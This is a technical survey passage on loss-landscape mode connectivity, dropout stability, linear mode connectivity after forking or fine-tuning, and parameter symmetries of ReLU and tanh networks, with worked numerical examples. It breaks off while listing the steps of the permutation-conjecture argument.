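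*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) attributes the connected valleys of the loss landscape to permutation and rescaling symmetries. Rescaling multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. This explanation is incomplete, because the two-neuron example has both symmetries and still has a barrier of 0.5.

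### Networks that work with half their neurons

A theorem that explains the low-loss curves measured between trained networks has to connect networks that compute different functions. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this for networks with a lot of spare capacity. In the paper, a solution is ε-dropout stable if at least half the neurons in every hidden layer can be switched off, and the outputs of the rest rescaled, without raising the loss by more than ε. In a deep network, this must also hold when only the layers from any given point upwards are halved. The name comes from dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, but the definition requires only one suitable choice of neurons to switch off.

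If A and B are both ε-dropout stable, a path γ joins them on which

L(γ(t)) ≤ max(L(A), L(B)) + ε

With one hidden layer, the construction goes like this:

1. Move A's output weights in a straight line to values that use only its good half.
2. The other neurons are now idle. Give them the input weights of B's good half.
3. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's half to B's half.
4. A's neurons are now idle. Use them as spare places to put B's neurons in the order they have in B.
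5. Give the idle neurons the input weights they have in B, and move the output weights in a straight line to B's values.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 change the function. With the input weights fixed, the output is linear in the output weights, so moving the output weights along a straight line mixes the outputs of the networks at its two ends. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex in the output, so the mixture's loss never exceeds the higher of the two networks' losses. In step 3, a single network holds half of A and half of B and averages their outputs, which is much safer than averaging their parameters, as the two-neuron example showed.

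For deeper networks, Kuditipudi and colleagues work down from the last hidden layer, and the number of straight segments in the path grows in proportion to the depth. Ten segments are enough at any depth under a stronger condition, noise stability, which roughly requires that small disturbances inside the network hardly affect the later layers. The proofs are for fully connected ReLU networks, though the dropout result also extends to convolutional networks if dropout removes whole channels.

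The bound is useful only if ε is small. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that small digit classifiers with 32 channels per layer were fairly dropout stable even when trained without dropout. For CIFAR-10 they trained VGG-11 with dropout, and its training accuracy fell from 99% to 95% when dropout was switched on. The loss stayed fairly low on the constructed path between two such networks, but on the straight line it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%. Networks trained without dropout had similar noise stability in all but the first few layers.

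*Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) applies the argument to the solutions that SGD finds. According to Baturin, it shows that the barriers between these solutions vanish as width grows, because wider networks are more dropout stable.

However, spare neurons don't connect every pair of solutions. For a network of any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a dataset on which some global minima aren't connected by any zero-loss path, even though two ReLU neurons could fit the data perfectly. The dataset depends on the width, and the construction is weak evidence about ordinary data. But it shows that any general theorem needs a condition on the solutions or on the size of the dataset.

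### Networks wider than their training set

Nguyen proved in 2019 that every sublevel set of the training loss is connected if the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, where N is the number of training examples. Any two parameter settings, whether or not training could have found them, are then joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the requirement to N + 1 neurons.

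The theorem again relies on a spare neuron. On N training examples, each hidden neuron produces a list of N numbers, and at most N such lists can be linearly independent. Among N + 1 neurons, at least one neuron's list is therefore a weighted sum of the others. One can set that neuron's output weight to zero and adjust the other neurons' output weights to compensate, without changing any output on the training set. This adjustment is matched only to the training examples, so the function may change on other inputs, and the theorem gives no guarantee about test error.

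The theorem also requires a convex loss, later layers that get narrower towards the output, and an activation function that is strictly increasing or decreasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, meets the activation requirement, but ordinary ReLU doesn't. The required width is a bigger problem in practice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first layer would need 50,001 neurons, while Draxler and colleagues put the usual width at dozens or hundreds of neurons or channels.

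Narrower networks may well have connected sublevel sets too. Nguyen shows that a network with one hidden layer of width N can have disconnected sublevel sets, but the proof requires as many training examples with linearly independent targets as there are hidden neurons. The network must therefore have at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, unlike a typical classifier with ten classes and hundreds of neurons.

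Baturin's 2026 theorem doesn't depend on the number of examples. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, n inputs, one output and no biases. Each neuron's incoming weight vector has a length of at most 1, and the objective adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute output weights. The loss must be convex, and its slope with respect to the output must be bounded, which admits binary cross-entropy but not squared error. For any fixed level above the best value that arbitrarily wide networks can approach, a path joins any two settings at or below that level and exceeds it by at most a constant times

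m^(−1/(n−1))

For levels close to the optimum, the rate slows to m^(−1/(n+1)). With a single input, the excess is exactly zero from four neurons upwards.

The proof rescales the active neurons until their incoming weight vectors have length 1, so each vector is a point on a sphere in n dimensions. As the number of neurons grows, some of these points must lie close together, and merging their neurons raises the loss only slightly. The mergers free enough neurons to hold a small reference network. Both endpoints can then move to the same reference network.

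The rate is so slow for large n because of the number of directions on the sphere. With four inputs, halving the bound takes eight times as many neurons. With the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, it takes 2³⁰⁷¹ times as many, which is no practical improvement on Freeman and Bruna's 2³⁰⁷². Baturin notes that the bound can be pessimistic when the active neurons occupy only a small part of the sphere. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or show that gradient descent would find the path.

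### Short paths and straight paths

For an image classifier of ordinary width and depth, dropout stability is the most useful of these conditions because one can test it on the trained network. The other theorems require a first layer wider than the training set, apply only to shallow networks, or connect only copies of one function. None of them explains why Garipov and colleagues could connect separate solutions with a path that bends only once.

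The length of path needed depends on the number of spare neurons. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and the smooth activation function tanh. If at least one neuron is redundant, a path of straight segments joins any two settings that compute the same function, without changing the function along the way. With one idle neuron, the general recipe takes nine segments for each swap. The swap in the table takes only seven because it combines neighbouring moves. Reordering 512 neurons can take 511 swaps, or 4,599 segments by the general recipe. If at least half the neurons are redundant, many swaps can happen at once, and seven segments are always enough for the whole path.

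Spare neurons don't necessarily lower the loss along the straight line. In the three-neuron example, the third neuron is idle at both ends, with all its weights at zero, so its weights stay at zero along the straight line from A to B. The loss in the middle is still 1, as with two neurons, and adding a thousand more idle neurons wouldn't change it. The zero-loss path is about 10.2 long, compared with 4 for the straight line.

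Baturin's experiments show the same contrast in trained networks with one, two or four inputs. Across 720 pairs of networks with 16 to 128 neurons, trained with a loss related to squared error, the loss along the better of the paths found by two methods never exceeded the chosen level by more than 0.00002. On the straight lines, the estimated upper bound on the excess ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, with a median of 0.048. The searches did less well with cross-entropy. For one pair, the loss along the best path found exceeded the chosen level by 80%, although a better path may exist.

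## Straight-line connectivity and what counts as one basin

Two networks are linearly mode connected if there is no loss barrier on the straight line between them. This is a much stronger condition than connection by a curve, because a curve has millions of parameters that can be adjusted to keep the loss low, while a straight line has none. A high loss on the line is therefore enough to rule out linear mode connectivity, but a failed search for a curve does not prove that no low-loss curve exists. The midpoint of the line is the average of the two networks' parameters, so linear mode connectivity implies that averaging them gives a working network.

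According to Yao and colleagues, researchers commonly observe straight-line connectivity between two networks after reordering the neurons of one to match the other's, or when the two networks share the early part of their training.

### Forking a training run

Frankle and colleagues measured how much training two networks have to share. Their method, instability analysis, works like this:

1. Train a network for k steps.
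2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, with different SGD noise (different data order and different random alterations of the images).
4. Measure the error barrier on the straight line between the results.

If the barrier is below 2%, they call the network at step k stable to SGD noise. At k = 0, the copies share nothing but their random initialisation. That is enough for LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, whose error rises by less than one percentage point along the line. For all the larger networks, the error on the line rises to the level of random guessing. These networks become stable only later, as the table shows. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, much harder to classify than CIFAR-10.)

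| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Initialisation | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart. To test whether this explained the results, Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full-length training run, with the learning rate schedule reset to the start. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so they depend on the state of the network at the fork.

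When ResNet-20 is forked after 3% of training, it may still be outside the basin where both copies will end up. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, cites earlier experiments in which the training loss rises a lot on the straight line from an early point of a run to its end. Yunis also looked for a sign that the landscape becomes more convex when stability sets in, and found none. The loss curves slightly downwards in some directions throughout training, and it is almost always convex along the line between two possible next updates, usually well before the onset of linear connectivity.

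The 3% figure also depends on the size of the perturbation. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) replaced continuing SGD noise with a single perturbation to one of two identical copies of a ResNet-20, then trained both on the same data in the same order. At initialisation, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier in the training loss. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only a perturbation about a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. Stability therefore grows throughout training rather than appearing at a single moment, and Frankle and colleagues' onset marks the point where the network can withstand ordinary SGD noise.

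Kwok and colleagues also tried to remove the barriers by reordering the neurons of one copy, but failed. This suggests the copies had learned different functions, although a better reordering might exist.

### Ridges on a mountainside

*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric picture of these results, comparing training to walking down a foggy mountainside with ridges at various heights. Two walkers who separate on top of a high ridge can descend on opposite sides of it, and the ridge will still stand between them in the valley. If they separate further down, they are already on the same side of that ridge, and only lower ridges can come between them.

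To test this picture, Singh and colleagues forked a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and measured the training error along the straight line between the copies throughout training. Copies forked at initialisation were separated by a wide ridge the whole time. Copies forked at epoch 1 or 2 descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a lower ridge appeared between them and lasted until the end. When the fork came at epoch 15, the error rose only slightly between the copies. This fits the onset that Frankle and colleagues found for the same network at 2,000 steps, which is about five epochs.

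They also derive an approximation for the height of the barrier. Let d = θ_B − θ_A be the difference between the two trained copies, and let H_A and H_B be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how the loss curves in each direction. If both copies are at minima, the excess loss at position t on the line is approximately

½ t(1−t) dᵀ[tH_A + (1−t)H_B]d

If the two Hessians are equal, the rise in loss is largest at the midpoint, where it equals ⅛ dᵀHd. The barrier therefore grows with the square of the distance between the networks and with the curvature along the line connecting them. Two networks can be far apart and still have almost no barrier between them if the loss curves very little in that direction.

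Singh and colleagues found that the formula gives roughly the right barrier heights for their forked networks. But it is a second-order approximation and can be well off when the minima are far apart. Their toy landscape, L(θ) = (θ+1)²(θ−1)², has minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier of 1 between them. The second derivative at both minima is 8 and the distance between them is 2, so the formula gives ⅛ × 8 × 2² = 4.

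The formula also takes the copies' final positions as given, so it doesn't explain why a late fork leaves them on the same side of the ridge. Yunis offers a possible explanation: the directions in which each weight matrix stretches its input most, its top singular vectors, settle early in training. In Yunis's experiments on several kinds of network, copies with no barrier between them also shared a small number of top singular vectors at the end of training. Copies from different original runs shared neither a low-loss line nor these vectors, even when they saw the same data in the same order after the fork. This correlation doesn't establish whether the shared vectors remove the barrier.

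### Fine-tuning from one pretrained network

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a different task. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are like copies forked very late in training, except that the task changes at the fork.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on new tasks using photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. They generally found no performance barrier between two fine-tuned networks, but they found clear barriers between two networks trained from scratch on the new task, even when both started from the same random weights.

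*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, attributes this to fine-tuning moving the parameters only a little, which keeps the networks close together. The distances Neyshabur and colleagues measured support that explanation for three of the four tasks. On clip art, for example, the fine-tuned networks were 178 apart and those trained from scratch were 822 apart. On chest X-rays, however, the distances were 200 and 255, and only the networks trained from scratch had a barrier between them. Such a small difference in distance seems unlikely to fully explain the barrier. Kwok and colleagues likewise found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height in fine-tuned language models, although the two were closely correlated in their small image classifiers.

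Kwok and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning is usually far more stable than training from scratch, but found that longer pretraining doesn't always make it more stable. They fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model, from checkpoints saved at steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 of its pretraining. The last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks. Fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems also became less stable with more pretraining. They suspect that the longest pretraining had fitted the models too closely to their original data, but they did not test this.

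Papers on merging language models sometimes overstate how certain it is that the models share a basin. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives the long shared training and the large number of parameters as reasons to expect linear connectivity, but is careful to add that neither guarantees a safe merger. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), by contrast, presents Neyshabur and colleagues' finding as a theorem about any networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and derives linear connectivity from it. But Neyshabur and colleagues reported only experiments on image classifiers. The derivation also assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

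### Hard cases for the word "basin"

A basin, as defined so far, is a set of solutions joined to one another by straight lines of low loss. This definition would place each trained network in exactly one basin only if linear connectivity were transitive, meaning that if A is connected to B and B to C, then A is also connected to C.

Two networks can each be linearly connected to a third without being linearly connected to each other, as in Garipov and colleagues' chains with one bend. In their VGG-16 chain, the test error stays low on the straight segments from each network to the bend, but rises to the level of guessing on the direct line between the two networks.

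A single neuron is enough to show how this happens. Take f(x) = a·relu(wx) with one training example, x = 1 with target 1, and squared error. For positive w, the loss is (aw − 1)², which is zero wherever aw = 1. Three such settings (w, a) are A = (2, ½), B = (1, 1) and C = (½, 2), and all three compute the same function. The loss peaks at the midpoint of each line:

| Line | Midpoint | aw at midpoint | Barrier |
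| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | (1.5, 0.75) | 1.125 | 0.016 |
| B to C | (0.75, 1.5) | 1.125 | 0.016 |
| A to C | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.5625 | 0.316 |

With a threshold of 0.02, A and B are in one basin and B and C are in one basin, but A and C are not. The zero-loss set is a curve, so a short straight line between two points on it stays close to the curve, while a long one cuts across the bend. Basins can therefore overlap, and B belongs to more than one.

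Transitivity may still hold approximately for many trained networks. *FedGuCci* (2024) tested it for federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data. Training two networks so that each had a low-loss line to the same fixed third network also lowered the barrier between the two. *Mode Combinability* (2023) reports a similar result for very wide networks with reordered neurons.

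A set of networks may not lie in a convex low-loss region even if every pair is linearly connected. For example, the loss can be low along all three edges of a triangle but high at its centre. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore define a basin as a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The loss must be nearly constant inside the set, with an average deviation of at most ε, and must rise by at least 2ε on average just outside it. For two networks fine-tuned on photographs, they report a basin with a mean test error of 21.1% and an ε of 0.38 percentage points. Pairs trained from scratch did not share a basin for any reasonable ε.

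Yunis tested convexity more directly by forking one run into many copies and sampling random weighted averages of all of them. When the fork came late enough, the averages almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy, while random perturbations of the copies almost always had a higher one. The copies also spread out in about as many directions as their number allows, which held for more than 300 copies of LeNet with no sign of a limit. The low-loss region between copies of one run therefore looks convex and has many dimensions. This doesn't make the loss a convex function there, since the loss can still rise and fall within a convex region.

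Those averages also show that trained networks are not at the lowest points of their region. Neyshabur and colleagues found points between two fine-tuned networks that perform slightly better than both, and suggest that these points lie closer to the centre of the basin. Kiss and colleagues found a small gain in test accuracy near each end of the line between reordered networks, which disappears when a network moves the same distance in a random direction. Singh and colleagues' formula can't predict such gains, because the curvature at a minimum is never negative, so the barrier the formula gives is never negative either.

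Whether two networks share a basin can also depend on whether error is measured on training or test data. Copies of ResNet-50 forked at epoch 18 have no barrier between them in test error, but Frankle and colleagues had to fork later to remove the barrier in training error. For Inception-v3, the barrier in training error remained even at the latest fork they tried.

Finally, two solutions can remain separated during training even when the loss is flat along the line between them. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the forking experiment with ResNet-20 and measured both loss and curvature along the line. As they moved the fork later in training, the loss barrier disappeared while the curvature still rose in the middle of the line. They argue that an entropic barrier can therefore remain after the loss barrier has gone.

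## Which parameter changes leave the function unchanged

In the single-neuron network f(x) = a·relu(wx), a loss barrier separated parameter settings that compute the same function. Distinguishing such barriers from those between settings that compute different functions requires knowing which parameter changes leave the function unchanged.

### Orbits and fibres

Parameter symmetries form a group because applying one after another gives a symmetry, each can be undone, and leaving the parameters unchanged is also a symmetry. The orbit of a parameter setting is the set of points that a given group can move it to. For the single neuron, every positive number c gives a symmetry that turns (w, a) into (cw, a/c), so the orbit of (1, 1) is the curve of points (c, 1/c).

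The fibre of a setting is the set of all settings that compute the same function. An orbit always lies inside one fibre, but a fibre can contain several orbits. The fibre of (1, 1) is the curve (c, 1/c). The zero function has a larger fibre, made up of the two coordinate axes (w = 0 or a = 0). Rescaling can't move a point from one axis to the other or across the origin, so this fibre has five orbits: the four half-axes and the origin.

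The quotient of parameter space by a group treats each orbit as a single point. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if every fibre is a single orbit. The quotient is then the model space, in which each function appears exactly once. If the group is incomplete, some functions still appear more than once in the quotient.

### The symmetries of ordinary layers

The table lists the main symmetries, and the survey derives most of them. Here z is the signal arriving at a neuron, a is the neuron's outgoing weight, and c is any positive number.

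| Where it applies | Change to the parameters | Why the output stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any ordinary hidden layer | Reorder the neurons with their weights | PᵀP is the identity |
| tanh neuron | Flip the sign of all its weights and its bias | −a·tanh(−z) = a·tanh(z) |
| ReLU neuron | Multiply incoming weights and bias by c, divide outgoing weights by c | (a/c)·relu(cz) = a·relu(z) |
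| Neuron followed by batch normalisation | Multiply incoming weights by c | The factor c cancels in (z − mean)/(standard deviation) |
| Two linear layers in a row | Replace W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹, for any invertible matrix g | W₂g⁻¹gW₁ = W₂W₁ |
| Softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities | Add the same vector to the weights of every class | All scores shift equally, and the common factor cancels |

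Rescaling the weights that feed a batch normalisation layer needs no compensating change in the next layer, because batch normalisation removes the scale of its input. The cancellation is slightly inexact because the software adds a small constant to the variance. The matrix symmetry also matters outside purely linear networks, since attention layers in transformers multiply weight matrices together directly.

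Image classifiers have fewer symmetries than one would expect from their number of activations. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) covers convolutional and residual networks. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image, so one can reorder or rescale whole channels but not individual positions. In a residual block, the shortcut adds the block's input to its output, so the output channels must keep the order and scale of the input channels. Only the channels inside the block can be reordered or rescaled freely.

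### Copies and flat directions

Permutations and sign flips are discrete, so they produce separate copies of a solution. Three hidden layers of 512 neurons have (512!)³ orderings, or about 4 × 10³⁴⁹⁹, slightly more than the figure from Ainsworth and colleagues quoted earlier. With tanh neurons there are also 2¹⁵³⁶ sign patterns, which brings the total to about 10³⁹⁶². These symmetries only swap or reverse the axes of parameter space, so they preserve distances, and the loss landscape has the same shape around each copy.

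Rescaling is continuous, unlike the discrete symmetries, which create an enormous number of copies of a network. As c changes smoothly from 1, the network moves along its orbit while the loss stays constant, so the landscape has a flat direction there. Each ReLU neuron normally contributes one flat direction. If the three layers of 512 neurons belong to a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the network has 932,362 parameters. Rescaling accounts for 1,536 flat directions, so it removes less than 0.2% of the dimensions.

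Applying the same symmetry from the table to both ends of a straight line doesn't change the barrier. Each symmetry maps the line to another straight line, and every point on the new line computes the same function as the matching point on the old one. The barrier therefore depends only on how the two networks are arranged relative to each other, so it is enough to transform one of them.

### One function, with a barrier of 600

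The network f(x) = w₂w₁x has two weights and no activation function. On a single example, x = 1 with target 1, its squared loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². For positive weights, this is the same loss as for the single ReLU neuron.

The settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both compute f(x) = x and have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 5.05, so their product is about 25.5 and the loss is about 24.5², or 600. But on the curve (s, 1/s), with s falling from 10 to 0.1, the product stays at 1 and the loss at zero.

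More generally, the barrier on the straight line from (c, 1/c) to (1/c, c) is

[(c − 1/c)/2]⁴

For large c, the barrier grows roughly as c⁴/16, without limit. At c = 1 the two settings coincide and the barrier is zero. The function is the same for every c, so the functions at the two ends of a straight line don't determine the height of the barrier between them. The function also doesn't determine the sharpness of a minimum. The largest second derivative of this loss in any direction is 4 at (1, 1) but about 200 at (10, 0.1). Deng and colleagues point out that rescaling can make a minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing the function.

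Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) extend the example to deep networks in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. They assume that some parameter setting reaches zero loss and that scaling the input of the last hidden layer's activation function scales its output by a power of the same factor. The loss barrier on the straight line between two zero-loss settings can then be arbitrarily high, even though a zero-loss curve joins them. Under a mild extra condition, it can stay arbitrarily high even after the best reordering of the last hidden layer's neurons. But if the weights stay below a fixed size, the barrier between rescaled copies has an upper limit.

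Training is unlikely to produce weights as lopsided as (10, 0.1). Under gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, w₁² − w₂² never changes, so a run can end at (10, 0.1) only if this difference started at 99.99. According to Deng and colleagues, gradient flow also preserves, for every ReLU neuron, the difference between the sum of its squared incoming parameters and the sum of its squared outgoing weights. They add that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes the two sums towards balance. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that straight-line connectivity occurs in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

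### How many pieces a minimum has

A discrete symmetry can also help to connect solutions. Zhao and colleagues show this for a linear network of l square matrices, each of size h × h, where the matrices of inputs X and targets Y are both invertible. The loss is zero exactly when

W_l ⋯ W₂W₁ = YX⁻¹

The right-hand side is invertible, so every weight matrix must be too. All but the last can be any invertible matrices, and the equation then determines the last one. The set of minima therefore has the same shape as a product of l − 1 copies of the group of invertible matrices.

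That group has two pieces, the matrices with positive determinant and those with negative determinant. Any continuous path between them passes through a matrix with determinant zero, which isn't invertible. The minimum therefore has 2^(l−1) pieces for every h. With two 1 × 1 matrices, the pieces are the two branches of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches, although both compute f(x) = x.

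Swapping two hidden neurons multiplies W₁ by a matrix with determinant −1, which moves the solution to the other piece. So if A and B lie in different pieces of a two-matrix network's minimum, swapping two neurons in A gives a setting that computes the same function and lies in the same piece as B, although the two pieces remain disconnected. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if h is at least 2, reordering neurons can bring any two minima of these networks into the same piece. The zero-loss path between them may still be curved.

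The count applies to networks whose hidden layers are no wider than the input and output. As in the earlier example with three ReLU neurons, one extra neuron can be enough to connect the pieces. If f(x) = w₂w₁x is given a second hidden neuron, and the hidden layer's incoming and outgoing weights are both (cos φ, sin φ), the network computes (cos²φ + sin²φ)x = x for every angle φ. Turning φ from 0° to 180° moves both weight vectors from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) while the loss stays at zero.

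Architecture also affects the number of connected pieces. With three 1 × 1 weights and data x = y = 1, zero loss requires w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂). This is defined whenever w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero, so the minimum has four pieces, one for each quadrant of the (w₁, w₂) plane. Adding a skip connection around the first two weights changes the output to w₃(w₂w₁x + x). Zero loss then requires w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂ + 1), which is undefined only on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = −1. The hyperbola cuts the plane into three regions, so the minimum has three pieces. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain why residual networks work so well, but their proof covers only 1 × 1 weights.

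### Are these all the symmetries?

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann proved in 1992 that reorderings and sign flips are almost the whole story. The exceptions are reducible settings, which meet at least one of these conditions:

- A neuron has an outgoing weight of zero.
- A neuron has incoming weights of zero, so its output is constant.
- Two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

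A parameter setting is reducible exactly when a narrower network could compute the same function. For an irreducible network with 512 hidden neurons, exactly 512! × 2⁵¹² settings of its parameters compute its function. Later work extended the theorem to networks with several hidden layers, again excluding some exceptional settings.

Reducible settings have larger fibres, because a redundant neuron leaves some parameters free. Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure to test whether two such settings compute the same function. It removes redundant neurons one at a time, flips signs until the remaining incoming weights are positive, and sorts the neurons by incoming weight and bias. Two settings compute the same function exactly when they end in the same form. Tracing the procedure backwards gives the whole fibre. Randomly chosen settings are almost never reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that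 training doesn't sample settings at random and may favour such simple solutions.

ReLU networks are harder. With one hidden layer, permutation and rescaling still account for the whole fibre on a dense set of settings, as Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves. Apart from routine redundancies such as idle or mergeable neurons, only one further kind of symmetry exists, and it comes from the identity

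relu(z) − relu(−z) = z

Flipping the sign of a neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore changes its output by a linear term. If several neurons flip together, their linear terms can cancel. Ramakrishnan's example has two inputs and three neurons:

relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + relu(−x₁ − 1) + relu(−x₂ − 1) − 6

Flipping all three neurons and changing the final constant from −6 to −10 gives the same function. The three linear terms add up to −4 for every input, and the new constant includes that −4. No reordering or positive rescaling of the neurons turns one parameter setting into the other.

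This small example contradicts a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023). The lemma builds on Rolnick and Kording's method for reconstructing a network from its function. A ReLU network's function is piecewise linear, and each neuron can produce a crease where it switches on or off. First-layer creases are straight, while later ones bend where they cross earlier ones. If all the relevant creases are visible and cross in the right way, their geometry determines each neuron's layer and weights, up to order and scale. But a crease alone doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, and Ramakrishnan's example depends on this ambiguity.

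*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the ambiguity about sides requires an exact cancellation, which almost any small change to the weights destroys. It also proves that every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open set of identifiable settings, meaning settings for which only reordered and rescaled copies compute the same function. Earlier theorems covered fewer architectures. Phuong and Lampert (2020) required that no layer be wider than the one before it, and Grigsby and colleagues required hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

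"Most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures, not parameter settings. An open set can be a tiny part of parameter space, so the theorem doesn't show how often a trained network is identifiable. It establishes the largest possible functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function. This maximum equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, so the digit classifier with 932,362 parameters has a functional dimension of at most 930,826.

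### Hidden symmetries in deep networks

Away from the identifiable settings, deep ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which neither permutation nor rescaling explains. Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which they arise:

- A neuron never switches on, so small changes to its weights do nothing.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect.
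- A later layer wipes out detail that earlier layers created, along with the influence of the parameters behind it.
- The signals reaching a neuron lie in a flat subspace, so changes to its weights that matter only outside that subspace have no effect.

To find out how common these are, they generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures and estimated each network's functional dimension. The table shows the share that reached the maximum when the input and all hidden layers had the same width.

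| Width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Full dimension is much rarer in deeper networks. Widening the hidden layers makes it more common only if the number of inputs grows too. With the number of inputs fixed at five, widening them slightly lowered the share of networks with full dimension. The estimates use a finite sample of inputs and can miss some dimensions, so the true shares may be higher. But a network with full dimension can still have discrete hidden symmetries, such as Ramakrishnan's sign flips. The networks were tiny and untrained, so the experiment provides little evidence about trained networks hundreds of neurons wide.

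A network can have hidden symmetries even when it has no redundant neurons. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of parameter settings at which some parameters can change continuously without affecting the function, even though no narrower version of the architecture could compute it. This differs from Sussmann's theorem, where any unexpected freedom to change the parameters implies that a smaller network could compute the same function.

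Some hidden symmetries arise only from the interaction of several layers. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not. They also study second-layer neurons with no negative weights or bias. Because the first hidden layer's outputs are never negative, these neurons are always active and behave like linear neurons. Several of them can be mixed as in a linear network, as long as their incoming parameters stay non-negative. These neurons can also absorb the linear terms left over when other neurons flip sign. For one family of networks with two hidden layers, which they call bottleneck architectures, Gegenfurtner and colleagues completely describe the fibres of almost all parameter settings and give an efficient test of whether two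 settings compute the same function.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) takes a more general approach, translating networks into formulas of a many-valued logic. A completeness theorem for that logic then yields a set of modifications that can turn a network into any equivalent one, though this set doesn't directly give the shape or dimension of a fibre.

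Deng and colleagues instead study symmetries that work at every parameter setting. They consider maps of the whole parameter space that satisfy a strong smoothness condition, roughly that a map's behaviour near any one point determines it everywhere. For fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks with at least two channels in every hidden layer, the only such maps that preserve the function combine a fixed permutation with positive rescaling. Hidden symmetries don't contradict this, because they exist only at particular settings and no map of this kind extends them to the rest of parameter space. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for every symmetry of this smooth, global kind, but two ReLU networks that compute the same function can still have different parameters after being reordered and rescaled.

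## The argument that separate basins are an artefact of neuron order

Networks have several parameter symmetries, but Entezari and colleagues argue that neuron order alone accounts for most of the loss barriers between trained networks. They leave out rescaling because SGD tends to balance the weights and so favours particular scales, but is equally likely to reach any neuron order.

### The conjecture

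The conjecture is that there is a width h such that every network at least that wide has a set S of solutions with two properties:

- With high probability, a solution reached by SGD belongs to S.
- Each solution θ in S has a permutation Q(θ). If every solution is reordered by its own permutation, the barrier between any two of them is approximately zero.

The formula in the paper reorders only one of the two networks. Writing P(θ, π) for θ reordered by π, it requires

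B(P(θ₁, Q(θ₁)), θ₂) ≈ 0

for all θ₁ and θ₂ in S. This is probably a slip. S would normally contain many reorderings of the same network, and a single Q(θ₁) would have to align θ₁ with all of them at once. The paper's informal version reorders both networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* states a weaker version, with a new permutation for each pair, and Sharma and colleagues point out that the existing evidence supports only this one.

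The argument for the conjecture has four steps:

1. Reordered copies of a network compute the same function, yet loss barriers separate them.
2. The barriers between independently trained networks look much like those between random reorderings of a single network.
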